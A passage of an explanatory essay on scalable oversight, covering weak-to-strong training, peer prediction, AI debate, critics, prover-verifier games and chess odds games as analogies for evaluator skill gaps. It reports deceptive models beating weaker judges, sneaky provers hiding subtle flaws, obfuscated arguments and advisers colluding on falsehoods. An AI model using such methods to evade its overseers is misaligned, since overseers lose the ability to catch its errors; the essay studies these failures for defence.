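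A simpler explanation is possible. The supervisor's labels are least reliable where it is unsure, so they may do less to counteract a competing goal there. The strong model could then make more errors in those cases without representing what its supervisor knows. Under either explanation, the errors would occur where the supervisor is least able to notice them.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Training only on the supervisor's confident and correct labels didn't lower the score. Putting a model of intermediate strength between the supervisor and the stronger model lowered it somewhat, which modestly supports the idea behind the chains of overseers discussed earlier.

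*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) later measured what share of a strong model's errors were confident mistakes on cases where the weak model was undecided. It compared four combinations of training methods on two datasets. On one dataset the share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%, so the training method can evidently matter a great deal, but the combination with the highest share there wasn't the worst on the other dataset. The study covers only eight settings, all with Llama models. Because it compares training methods rather than skill gaps, it doesn't test whether the effect grows with the gap.

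More capable models don't always deceive more. When *DecepEval* (2026) induced models to deceive, the stronger ones generally deceived less in tasks that involved using tools, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding.

### Training without asking for a verdict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The strong form of the claim predicts only that checking becomes no better than guessing. Training against a judge that does worse than guessing tends to reward the wrong answers.

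They had better results when they used the weak model differently. In *peer prediction*, the weak model doesn't decide which answer is right. It estimates how likely another model is to give answer *B*, first without and then with answer *A* in front of it. The reward for *A* is the improvement:

$$\text{score}(A) = \ln P(B \mid A) - \ln P(B)$$

If reading *A* raises the estimated probability of *B* from 10% to 20%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will say, including their likely mistakes.

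Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training with peer prediction then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the weak model supplying the scores was about 60 times smaller. Peer prediction worked better than using a judge with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, it became more resistant to deception as the size gap between the models widened.

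How much harm a skill gap does therefore depends on what the weaker party has to do. But peer prediction's mathematical guarantee covers only a model that deceives alone, and several models that coordinated on the same falsehood could still predict one another's answers. The method also needs other models whose answers are worth predicting, which may be hard to find for a system far ahead of the rest.

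### What would separate the gap from the level

Wang's design could separate the two explanations with a wider range of models. Let *e* be the judge's skill, *s* the trained model's skill, and *t* the number of training steps before the model fools the judge to some fixed degree. A simple version of the test would fit

$$\ln t = a + b\,e - c\,s$$

The level explanation predicts that *c* is zero, and the gap explanation predicts that *b* equals *c*. If *c* is positive but smaller than *b*, both the gap and the level matter. Wang had only two values of *s*, and neither model was clearly better than any of its judges. A stronger test would use five or six trained models, some much worse than the judges and some much better.

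The researchers would have to measure every judge on the same fixed set of answers, so that *e* didn't change with the model in training. They would also need to record how much each model had changed, because a larger model may learn more per step. A control with true answers would show whether each model could learn the task at all, since a model that can't find correct answers has little to learn except how to please the judge. In Wang's experiment, that control raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but gave no clear gain for the smaller one.

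A version with human evaluators could start from the programming task that Wen and colleagues used. Researchers would train weaker and stronger models against simulated novices and experts, then have real novices and experts check the same set of wrong programs from each model. The problems would have to be equally hard, and both models would need the same amount of training against the judge. If only the evaluator's skill matters, experts should miss the stronger model's errors no more often than the weaker model's.

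## Whether debate and other help let a weaker judge catch more

Debate relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, a difference Christiano pointed out for software. The club player who likes the losing capture can't find the quiet reply that refutes it. But if someone plays that reply on the board and continues for six moves, the player will see that the capture loses the rook.

### The argument for debate

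*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other, with a person choosing the winner. Its central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because the opponent can win by exposing any lie.

In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of the passport, but can easily see how each point affects the case for Bali. The debate also stays short because it follows one line of argument instead of covering everything about both places.

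Similarly, two strong Go programs could settle whether a move is good by playing out the game, and a novice could count the score. Zane banned this in the chess games with lying advisers.

Irving and colleagues also make the argument mathematically. Let *H* be a judge who can do only quick calculations, and let *q* be a question. After one statement *x* from the first debater and one objection *y* from the second, the first debater can be sure of winning if

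$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, there is some statement that the judge will accept no matter what the opponent says against it. Each further round adds another pair of moves. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks answers without an opponent can settle only problems in NP.

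For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2²⁰) and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half the same way, and after 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge can check whether it is prime with at most 172 divisions, without counting any primes.

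The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge answers the small final question correctly. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might get it wrong, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe and may not understand the terms in a technical debate.

The truth may not always be easier to argue for. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations with AI models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth. Truth also gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. These were conversations rather than debates, so they don't show how persuasive a false claim is when an opponent can refute it.

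### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob wins the dispute about primes only if he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, and sometimes he can't. Suppose a quick test has shown him that a very large number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about one of the ranges, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses at each split, the chance that his first 20 guesses are all correct is about one in a million.

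Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that even an honest opponent who knows there is a flaw can't point to it. This is a serious problem for debate because the judge relies on the opponent to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem also arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

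One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, but then the debate is no longer short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have one debater, the *prover*, break a claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the *estimator*, give each one a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

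Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't give a more accurate probability for any step, so it has no estimate to challenge. The whole argument can still be certain to fail, because a hundred 1% chances of error can add up to 100%. The estimator can reject the conclusion without finding the false step.

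A dishonest estimator could use the same method against a sound argument by lowering the probability of each of its 100 steps by one percentage point. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. Suppose the conclusion needs only 51 of the 100 steps to be true. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, the expected number of false steps is one, so the chance that 50 or more are false is at most 1/50, or 2%. In software, a large set of overlapping tests can provide this kind of evidence.

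Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable steps can win. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable. (Their July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.) The method prevents misses but allows false alarms, much like Christiano's policy of sending back any program that is hard to check. It would reject a correct proof if the prover could find only a fragile way to break it down.

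### When the judge can't see the text

The early experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues had a small model judge which handwritten digit an image showed. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels of the digit, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels.

Later experiments used stories that only the debaters had read, and the debaters could show the judge verified quotations:

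| Experiment | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The experiments also suggest that debate could work better as the debaters improve. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled consultant would be better at that. Khan and colleagues tested this by making their models more persuasive, and judges became more accurate in debate but less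 accurate in consultancy. However, when Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy.

These judges mainly lacked information rather than skill. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which added tasks without a hidden text, debate beat consultancy on every task. But consultancy is easy to beat, because half of the consultants have to argue for the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and even then the judge did better by reading the text. On the other tasks, a weaker judge gained little or nothing from debate.

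An opponent still helped judges reject wrong answers. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. With an opponent present, they accepted right choices slightly less often and wrong choices much less often, which would make their verdicts safer to train on.

### People and models judging Claude Opus 4.5

The largest recent test with people comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on scientific and technical topics. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, restricting an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided they weren't viable. Two copies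 of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for each statement, and neither had a text that the judge couldn't see.

The study involved 507 people in five experiments. Its main result comes from 92 of them, who chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again on their own. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

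Looking at who changed their minds makes the difference clearer:

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 people (35%) | 4 of 38 people (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 people (41%) | 18 of 41 people (44%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to switch answers as people who had been right, which is good evidence that the debates helped them tell true from false. After consultancy, both groups were about equally likely to switch. However, the final accuracy of 57.6% is low. With 92 people, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

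People learned from the debates despite their prior beliefs, which Irving and colleagues had feared might prevent it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19, on which people often have firm views. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, both among people who accepted the scientific consensus and among sceptics.

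Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. These are the results for models that had no instructions about what to believe beforehand:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

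Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant.

### Why the most outmatched judges gained most

Carro and colleagues think the skill gap was probably largest for their human judges, yet these judges gained the most. They also had much more room to improve, so their gains don't necessarily show that debate works best for badly outmatched judges. The people started below chance, while the models probably knew many of the facts from their training, and most of them started above 80%.

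The low starting accuracy was partly deliberate. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics and wanted about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The samples were generally close to an even split, and the researchers removed some responses at random where they weren't. In the debate group, the 45 people with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, and the 47 with a true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. If 90% of people had started with a true belief and the gains had been the same, the overall improvement would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 16.

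Doubt may also explain some of the improvement from 20.0%, because people who abandon a false belief and then guess will be right half the time. But doubt alone would have made the other group less accurate, and that group improved too. Neither group's change was statistically significant by itself.

The models' results also count against the idea that a larger gap makes debate more useful. Gemma-3-4B is far weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and it lost more accuracy than any other judge in the table. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation of the gap tentative, because they didn't vary the gap directly and people differ from models in other ways.

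A better explanation may be that the debates gave people facts they didn't have. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Someone who didn't know this needed information more than skill. So the experiment may be closer to the hidden stories than to the case of the club player, who can see every piece.

More confident people were also right more often. After reading the debate, 61% of those who judged alone or were about to discuss it with others were right, compared with 74% of those in this group who were at least 75% confident. When the researchers combined answers in groups of three and weighted the votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy.

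### When a critic helps

If debate doesn't always help, a developer needs some way to predict when it will. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles in which the judge could see everything. One model proposed an answer and defended it. In some runs, a copy of the model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers:

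| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | None detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | None detected |

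The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the results by itself. The larger Qwen pair had a gap of 8.5 points and benefited, while the smaller pair had a gap of 13.2 points and didn't. The critic's lead over the judge at recognising wrong answers was a better predictor. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was barely better than the judge at this, so it could add little.

The judges also used the critics differently. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often they had checked the claims themselves. In debates, the successful judges did so at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, apparently because it summarised what the critic said instead of testing it. Help can therefore make an evaluator check less carefully, which would be dangerous if the critic were wrong or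 dishonest.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while their false alarms hardly changed. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. That reduces the computation the method needs, but it also means that these experiments don't test the long exchanges on which the theoretical argument for debate depends. Further rounds could still be useful in training, as in the 2026 mathematics experiment where letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge.

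### Advisers who settle their own disagreements

Debaters have to defend their answers even after hearing a better argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two advisers instead identify the premise or step they disagree on, and each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they still disagree after five turns, the judge decides.

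The researchers used 620 difficult questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one had been right. The judges were two much weaker models. Their average accuracy depended on the help they received:

| Help for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Two advisers who resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Choosing at random between the advisers' answers would have scored 50%, so debate helped these judges no more than learning the two answers would have. Resolving the disagreement helped more, but always copying the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The benefit of resolution also depended on which models gave the advice. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, judges scored 56.5% with resolution and 59.3% when the advisers didn't interact. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, they scored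 67.6% with resolution and 54.6% without interaction.

Jiang and colleagues found that resolution had the greatest advantage over debate when the judge was weakest. This makes sense, because the judge had little left to do. The advisers reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. Resolution mostly replaces the judge's assessment with the advisers', so its accuracy depends on them. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are broadly honest and warn that two models can agree on a wrong answer. Two dishonest advisers could do so deliberately, and a judge who nearly always accepts their agreement wouldn't stop them.

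### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a system to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they first trained a model only to get the right answers, its accuracy improved, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to assess.

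They then trained a large model, the *prover*, together with a smaller *verifier*. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then randomly assigned either a helpful role, which rewarded it most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, or a sneaky role, which rewarded it most for doing so with incorrect ones. The verifier learned from these solutions in the next round, which the judges in the earlier training experiments couldn't do.

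The verifier became harder to fool as training went on. People also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier model had checked solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose flaws had grown more subtle, so a developer would want to release the prover only in its helpful role.

Legibility also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, though the difference shrank in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. It can be worth accepting if legibility lets people catch enough of the errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gets 950 of 1,000 problems right, but reviewers catch only 20% of its 50 errors and miss 40. A more legible model gets only 900 right, but reviewers catch 70% of its 100 errors and miss 30.

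Kirchner and colleagues relied on an answer key during training, both to reward the prover and to correct the verifier. On problems without known answers, nobody could correct the verifier when it accepted a wrong solution.

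## Whether the same gap matters less at higher skill levels

Debate, critics and legible solutions help an evaluator whose own skill stays the same. Developers can also train or hire better evaluators, but the systems improve in the meantime. If evaluators and systems improve by the same amount, the skill gap doesn't change, but oversight might become easier, become harder or stay the same.

### Choosing a measure of the gap

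Elo ratings can't show whether the same skill gap matters less at higher levels, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If a 200-point gap began to matter less among stronger players, their results would bring their ratings closer together until the formula matched those results again.

The answer can be different for other measures of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of a player's hours of study adds 200 rating points. A player with 1,000 hours is then 200 points behind one with 2,000 and should score 24%. A player with 10,000 hours is only about 28 points behind one with 11,000 and should score 46%, so the same 1,000-hour gap matters much less for the second pair. But a player with half the opponent's hours should score 24% at every level, so the answer depends on whether we measure the gap as a difference or a ratio.

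Ratings also describe whole games, whereas an evaluator often checks one move at a time. One LessWrong contributor suggested modeling a game as a contest over about 30 moves. If the moves were independent and the player with the better total won, the gap on a single move would be smaller by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. A 300-point gap would shrink to about 55 points, so the stronger player would make the better move only about 58% of the time. Alternatively, the two players may choose equally good moves most of the time and differ only in how often they blunder, in which case the gap would show up almost entirely in a few moves.

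The question therefore has to be about error detection, and the gap has to be measured by something other than performance on the oversight task, such as general ability.

### When a higher level helps the overseer

The straight parts of the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted give an exact condition. Let the overseer's general ability be *e* and the system's be *e* + *D*. If the overseer's slope is $m_G$ and the system's is $m_H$, their ratings at the oversight game are

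$$E_G = a_G + m_G\,e \qquad E_H = a_H + m_H\,(e + D)$$

where $a_G$ and $a_H$ set the heights of the two lines. Subtracting gives the overseer's lead:

$$E_G - E_H = (a_G - a_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,e - m_H D$$

If both parties gain one point of general ability, *D* stays the same and the overseer's lead changes by $m_G - m_H$. Detection therefore improves at higher skill levels only if the overseer's slope is steeper than the AI system's.

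The table shows the overseer's chance of success when the system is always 200 points ahead in general ability. It assumes that an overseer and a system would be evenly matched if both had a general ability of 1000.

| Overseer's general ability | Overseer's slope 1.5, system's 1 | Both slopes 1 | Overseer's slope 1, system's 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| 1200 | 36% | 24% | 9% |
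| 1400 | 50% | 24% | 5% |
| 1800 | 76% | 24% | 2% |

Even where the overseer's slope is steeper, the gap lowers the overseer's rating by the same amount, $m_H D$ or 200 points, at every skill level. The overseer does better at higher levels because its advantage over a system of equal ability has grown. A developer who sees detection improve therefore can't assume that the gap has become harmless.

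The gap and level explanations are both special cases of this formula. Only the gap matters if the two slopes are equal, and only the overseer's level matters if the system's slope is zero. Wang found something close to the second case when the same judges faced a smaller and a larger model in training.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's slope was steeper, so the fitted lines predict better detection at the same gap when both models are stronger. Backdoor Code had the opposite pattern. Its overseers started ahead, but the lines eventually cross, at a general ability of

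$$\frac{a_G - a_H}{m_H - m_G}$$

Beyond that point, an overseer would usually lose even to a system of equal general ability. Engels and colleagues think this explains why, in their estimates for Backdoor Code, a chain of two oversight steps works best over a middle range of gaps, but a single step is best again for larger ones. The longer chain is useful only while overseers have the advantage.

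The lines must eventually level off. A gap in general ability makes no difference when both parties are on the same plateau, so it matters most at intermediate levels of ability.

The upper plateau doesn't necessarily favour the overseer, though. In Counting-to-21, for example, no amount of ability made up for going second. Oversight gets worse at higher skill levels if the overseer's curve flattens while the system's is still rising, because any further improvement then helps only the system. Human evaluators could end up in this position, since human skill presumably has a limit.

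### Draws near perfect play

Strong chess players draw more of their games, as Milvang's figures showed. With more draws, the same skill gap matters less to a weaker player who only needs to avoid losing, but more to one who has to win. Suppose a player is 200 points weaker than the opponent and so scores 24%, counting a draw as half a win. If 20% of their games are draws, the weaker player wins 14% and loses 66%. If 40% are draws, the weaker player wins 4% and loses 56%.

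An overseer who only has to prevent a disaster may be more like the player who needs a draw. But a draw doesn't show that the weaker player understood the stronger one's moves. It also doesn't show that the weaker player made no mistakes, because in many chess positions a player can give away a piece and still draw.

ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* predicts that no chess program will ever rise above a rating of about 4000, because a program that strong could always hold a draw. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, was rated around 3500. If the prediction is right, a gap in computing power will eventually stop mattering at chess, because extra power will no longer improve play. This would help a human evaluator little, since the best human players are rated below 2900.

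### Endgames that baffle the world champion

Solved endgames provide a harder test of whether skill helps people follow superhuman play. An *endgame tablebase* lists the outcome, under perfect play, of every position with a given set of pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from every checkmate. The endgame of king and queen against king and rook has about 1.9 million positions, and the longest win takes 31 moves.

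Most tournament players assume they can win this endgame. ChessBase's Frederic Friedel had several of them try it against a computer's perfect defence. Walter Browne, a former US champion, couldn't win within 50 moves from one of the two positions that take longest to win. Peter Leko, then 14, also failed. The next morning he said he had worked out the method in bed in the dark, and he then won without a mistake. Few people could learn as quickly as Leko, who later played for the world championship, but his case shows that a good enough player can come to understand perfect play.

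Friedel got a different result with six pieces. He visited Garry Kasparov's training camp, where four leading analysts were helping the world champion prepare for a match. According to ChessBase, he gave them two positions from the middle of a win lasting more than 200 moves. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one position to the other, and any slip would have allowed a draw. The team only had to say which position came first, not find the moves, but after a few minutes they laughed and said it was impossible.

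This was a checking task, and a newcomer to chess could have matched the team by tossing a coin. People often say that a grandmaster understands the moves in these endings no better than someone who learned the rules yesterday. The story fits that remark, but it is one informal trial. The team also gave up instead of answering a series of such questions, on which experts might still have done slightly better than chance.

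If the remark is true, it counts against the simple forms of both the gap explanation and the level explanation. Kasparov was far more skilled than a beginner and closer to perfect play, yet neither advantage helped him. The plateau model explains this better. When a task is hard enough, every human is on the lower plateau, and differences in skill between them have no effect.

Most solved endgames are less baffling than this. In a 2002 review of John Nunn's book *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, Haworth thought the endgame still had understandable themes, although it increasingly resembled a maze that computers could navigate better than people. In about two-thirds of the human games the book examines, the players reached the theoretically correct result. But both sides often gave away many moves on the way, so an evaluator who looked only at results would have missed a lot of bad play.

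Skilled people can also use perfect play to teach others. Nunn (1993) listed checking and correcting existing endgame theory among the uses of these databases. ChessBase's *Nunn on Understanding Chess Endgames* (2009) credits his books with explaining many of the databases' mysteries in terms people could understand. Nunn was a grandmaster, whereas a beginner with the same database would have had the correct answers but probably couldn't have explained them. In this way, a more skilled evaluator could get more out of a superhuman system even if the gap stayed the same.

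Experts can still share a mistake. The same review describes a position from a 1946 game between Max Euwe and Daniel Yanofsky that five endgame books list as a draw. Nunn gives a pawn move that he says wins, and none of the five books includes it. If he is right, a reader who consulted all five would have become more confident in a wrong answer. The books may have relied on one another, so these may not be five separate failures of analysis. An organisation that replaces novice evaluators with experts can't assume that the experts will make independent errors.

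Research on language models has not settled whether the same skill gap matters less at higher levels. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but stronger models' errors were harder to catch. When both the checker and the model it checks improve, these effects work in opposite directions, and either could be larger.

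### How much a knight is worth

Players of very different strengths can still have a close game if the stronger one starts without some of their pieces, an arrangement called *odds*. The number of pieces needed gives another measure of a skill gap. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, quotes estimates by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman of how large a rating gap an extra knight makes up for:

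| Weaker player | Rating gap that a knight offsets |
|---|---|
| International Master | about 1,000 points |
| Rated 1800 | about 600 points |
| Rated 1400 | about 400 points |
| Rated 1100 | about 300 points |
| Rated 900 | about 200 points |
| Average eight-year-old | perhaps 50 points |

A player rated 1400 needs an extra knight to make up for a 400-point rating gap, while an International Master needs a much smaller head start. By this measure, the same gap matters less at higher levels, because weak players often lose pieces by accident and an extra knight may not last long enough to help them. Only the value of the head start changes with skill, however. In an ordinary game, the gap still lowers the weaker player's expected score by the same amount at every level.

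This matters for oversight because developers can also give evaluators advantages, such as access to a system's records or the ability to rerun it. The straight-line model treats the overseer's head start as a separate term from the effect of the gap, but Kaufman's informal estimates suggest that skilled evaluators may get more out of the same help. Similarly, a second run of the assistant helped Xu's safety monitors much more when they had a rule for using it.

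### A queen against two different programs

titotal, an amateur who would be rated roughly 1100 by FIDE, tested how large an advantage was enough to beat Stockfish 14, a program rated around 3550. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half. When it gave up only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get a single win, and with knight odds titotal lost every time.

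By the usual count, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. But a rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so with rook odds titotal was at first effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms. An advantage like that may come into use too late to help a weak player. With queen odds, titotal could trade pieces at every opportunity, which left Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps. He concluded that there is always some advantage in resources that greater intelligence can't overcome.

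Later programs undermined the main result. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming strong replies, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position against someone who makes mistakes. Developers working with Leela, the superhuman program from the earlier teamwork experiment, built versions for odds games. According to a reader's comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained these versions against networks that imitate human players.

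Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the queen-odds version's performance between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the players had. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimated that a person needed to be close to International Master strength to break even with it in blitz, a fast form of chess. titotal's blitz rating on Lichess, where the program plays, was 1200.

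Although the conditions weren't identical, an extra queen helped far more against Stockfish than against this version of Leela. The difference came mainly from Leela's preparation for odds games rather than its general strength at chess. An overseer's safety margin could similarly disappear if a system learned to exploit human mistakes, even if its general ability stayed the same.

### Masters with an extra rook

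At the supervised Jerusalem event, strong players rated from about 1900 to 2463 played 31 games against Leela, which started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

The chess engine usually won through complicated tactics. A master could have spotted each one with enough time, but there were too many of them. Nobody beat the engine with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%, so a fairly small number of errors was enough to lose the advantage of an extra rook.

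Leela Chess Zero estimated what rating a person would need for an even match at this slow pace:

| Leela starts without | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|
| Two knights | about 2000 |
| A rook | about 2400 |
| A knight | about 2600 |

Stronger players need less help, but they are also closer to Leela in skill, so these estimates don't show that a fixed gap matters less at higher levels. An experiment that improves only the evaluator has the same problem.

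Thinking time had a large effect. In blitz games at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909, compared with 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. An expert could therefore be a much worse evaluator when short of time.

Even the best players struggle against Leela at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters tried to achieve a winning score over 30 games, but only Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz, succeeded. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost one blitz match 14–2 at knight odds and another 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Leela's better hardware in the second match was one reason it made less,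 but a world-class player had still misjudged how much help he needed.

Public games cover a much wider range of players. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorted these games by handicap, time limit and the human's rating, but the results probably make Leela look too strong. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing often carry on. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace, or resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. One person played more than a thousand games and distorted the results for one rating group. The data therefore can't give a reliable estimate of how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

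One reader who had played only about 15 normal games of chess eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. Once most of the other pieces were gone, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger, which Kasparov's team couldn't do in the six-piece endgame. Restricting what a system can do may therefore make a large skill gap manageable without raising the evaluator's skill.

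### From beginners to Magnus Carlsen

In *Deception Chess*, Zane worried that players might fail to tell good advice from bad when the skill gap is very wide, as it is between beginners and Magnus Carlsen.

After the second game, one reader argued that a large enough gap will confuse not only beginners but also someone well above average. The masters who lost with an extra rook fit this view, although they were playing against Leela rather than judging its advice, and nobody warned them about its traps. The two advised games can't settle the question because both the gap and the player's skill level changed between them.

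A rough model shows how a higher level could help while the gap stayed the same. Suppose a player can look *e* moves ahead and a lying adviser can look two moves further. The liar needs a bad move whose refutation is too deep for the player but not for the liar. Suppose also that there is one tempting bad move on each turn, and that a share $r^k$ of these moves have refutations more than *k* moves deep. The chance that the liar can use the one on a given turn is

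$$r^e - r^{e+2} = r^e\,(1 - r^2)$$

If *r* is 0.7, the chances are:

| Moves the player can look ahead | Chance of a usable lie on one turn | Chance of at least one in 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | over 99% |
| 6 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 44% |

The gap is two moves in every row, but the stronger players give the liar far fewer opportunities. The risk over a whole game falls much more slowly, and one bad move can lose a chess game. A higher skill level would therefore help more when an evaluator checks a single recommendation than when they rely on the same adviser for 40 turns.

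The benefit also depends on how quickly flaws become rarer with depth. If *r* is 0.95 instead of 0.7, going from 2 moves of foresight to 10 lowers the chance of a usable lie only from about 9% to 6%. Tic-tac-toe has no deep flaws, so a little skill removes the danger completely. In an endgame that takes more than 200 accurate moves to win, looking 10 moves ahead is hardly better than looking 2.
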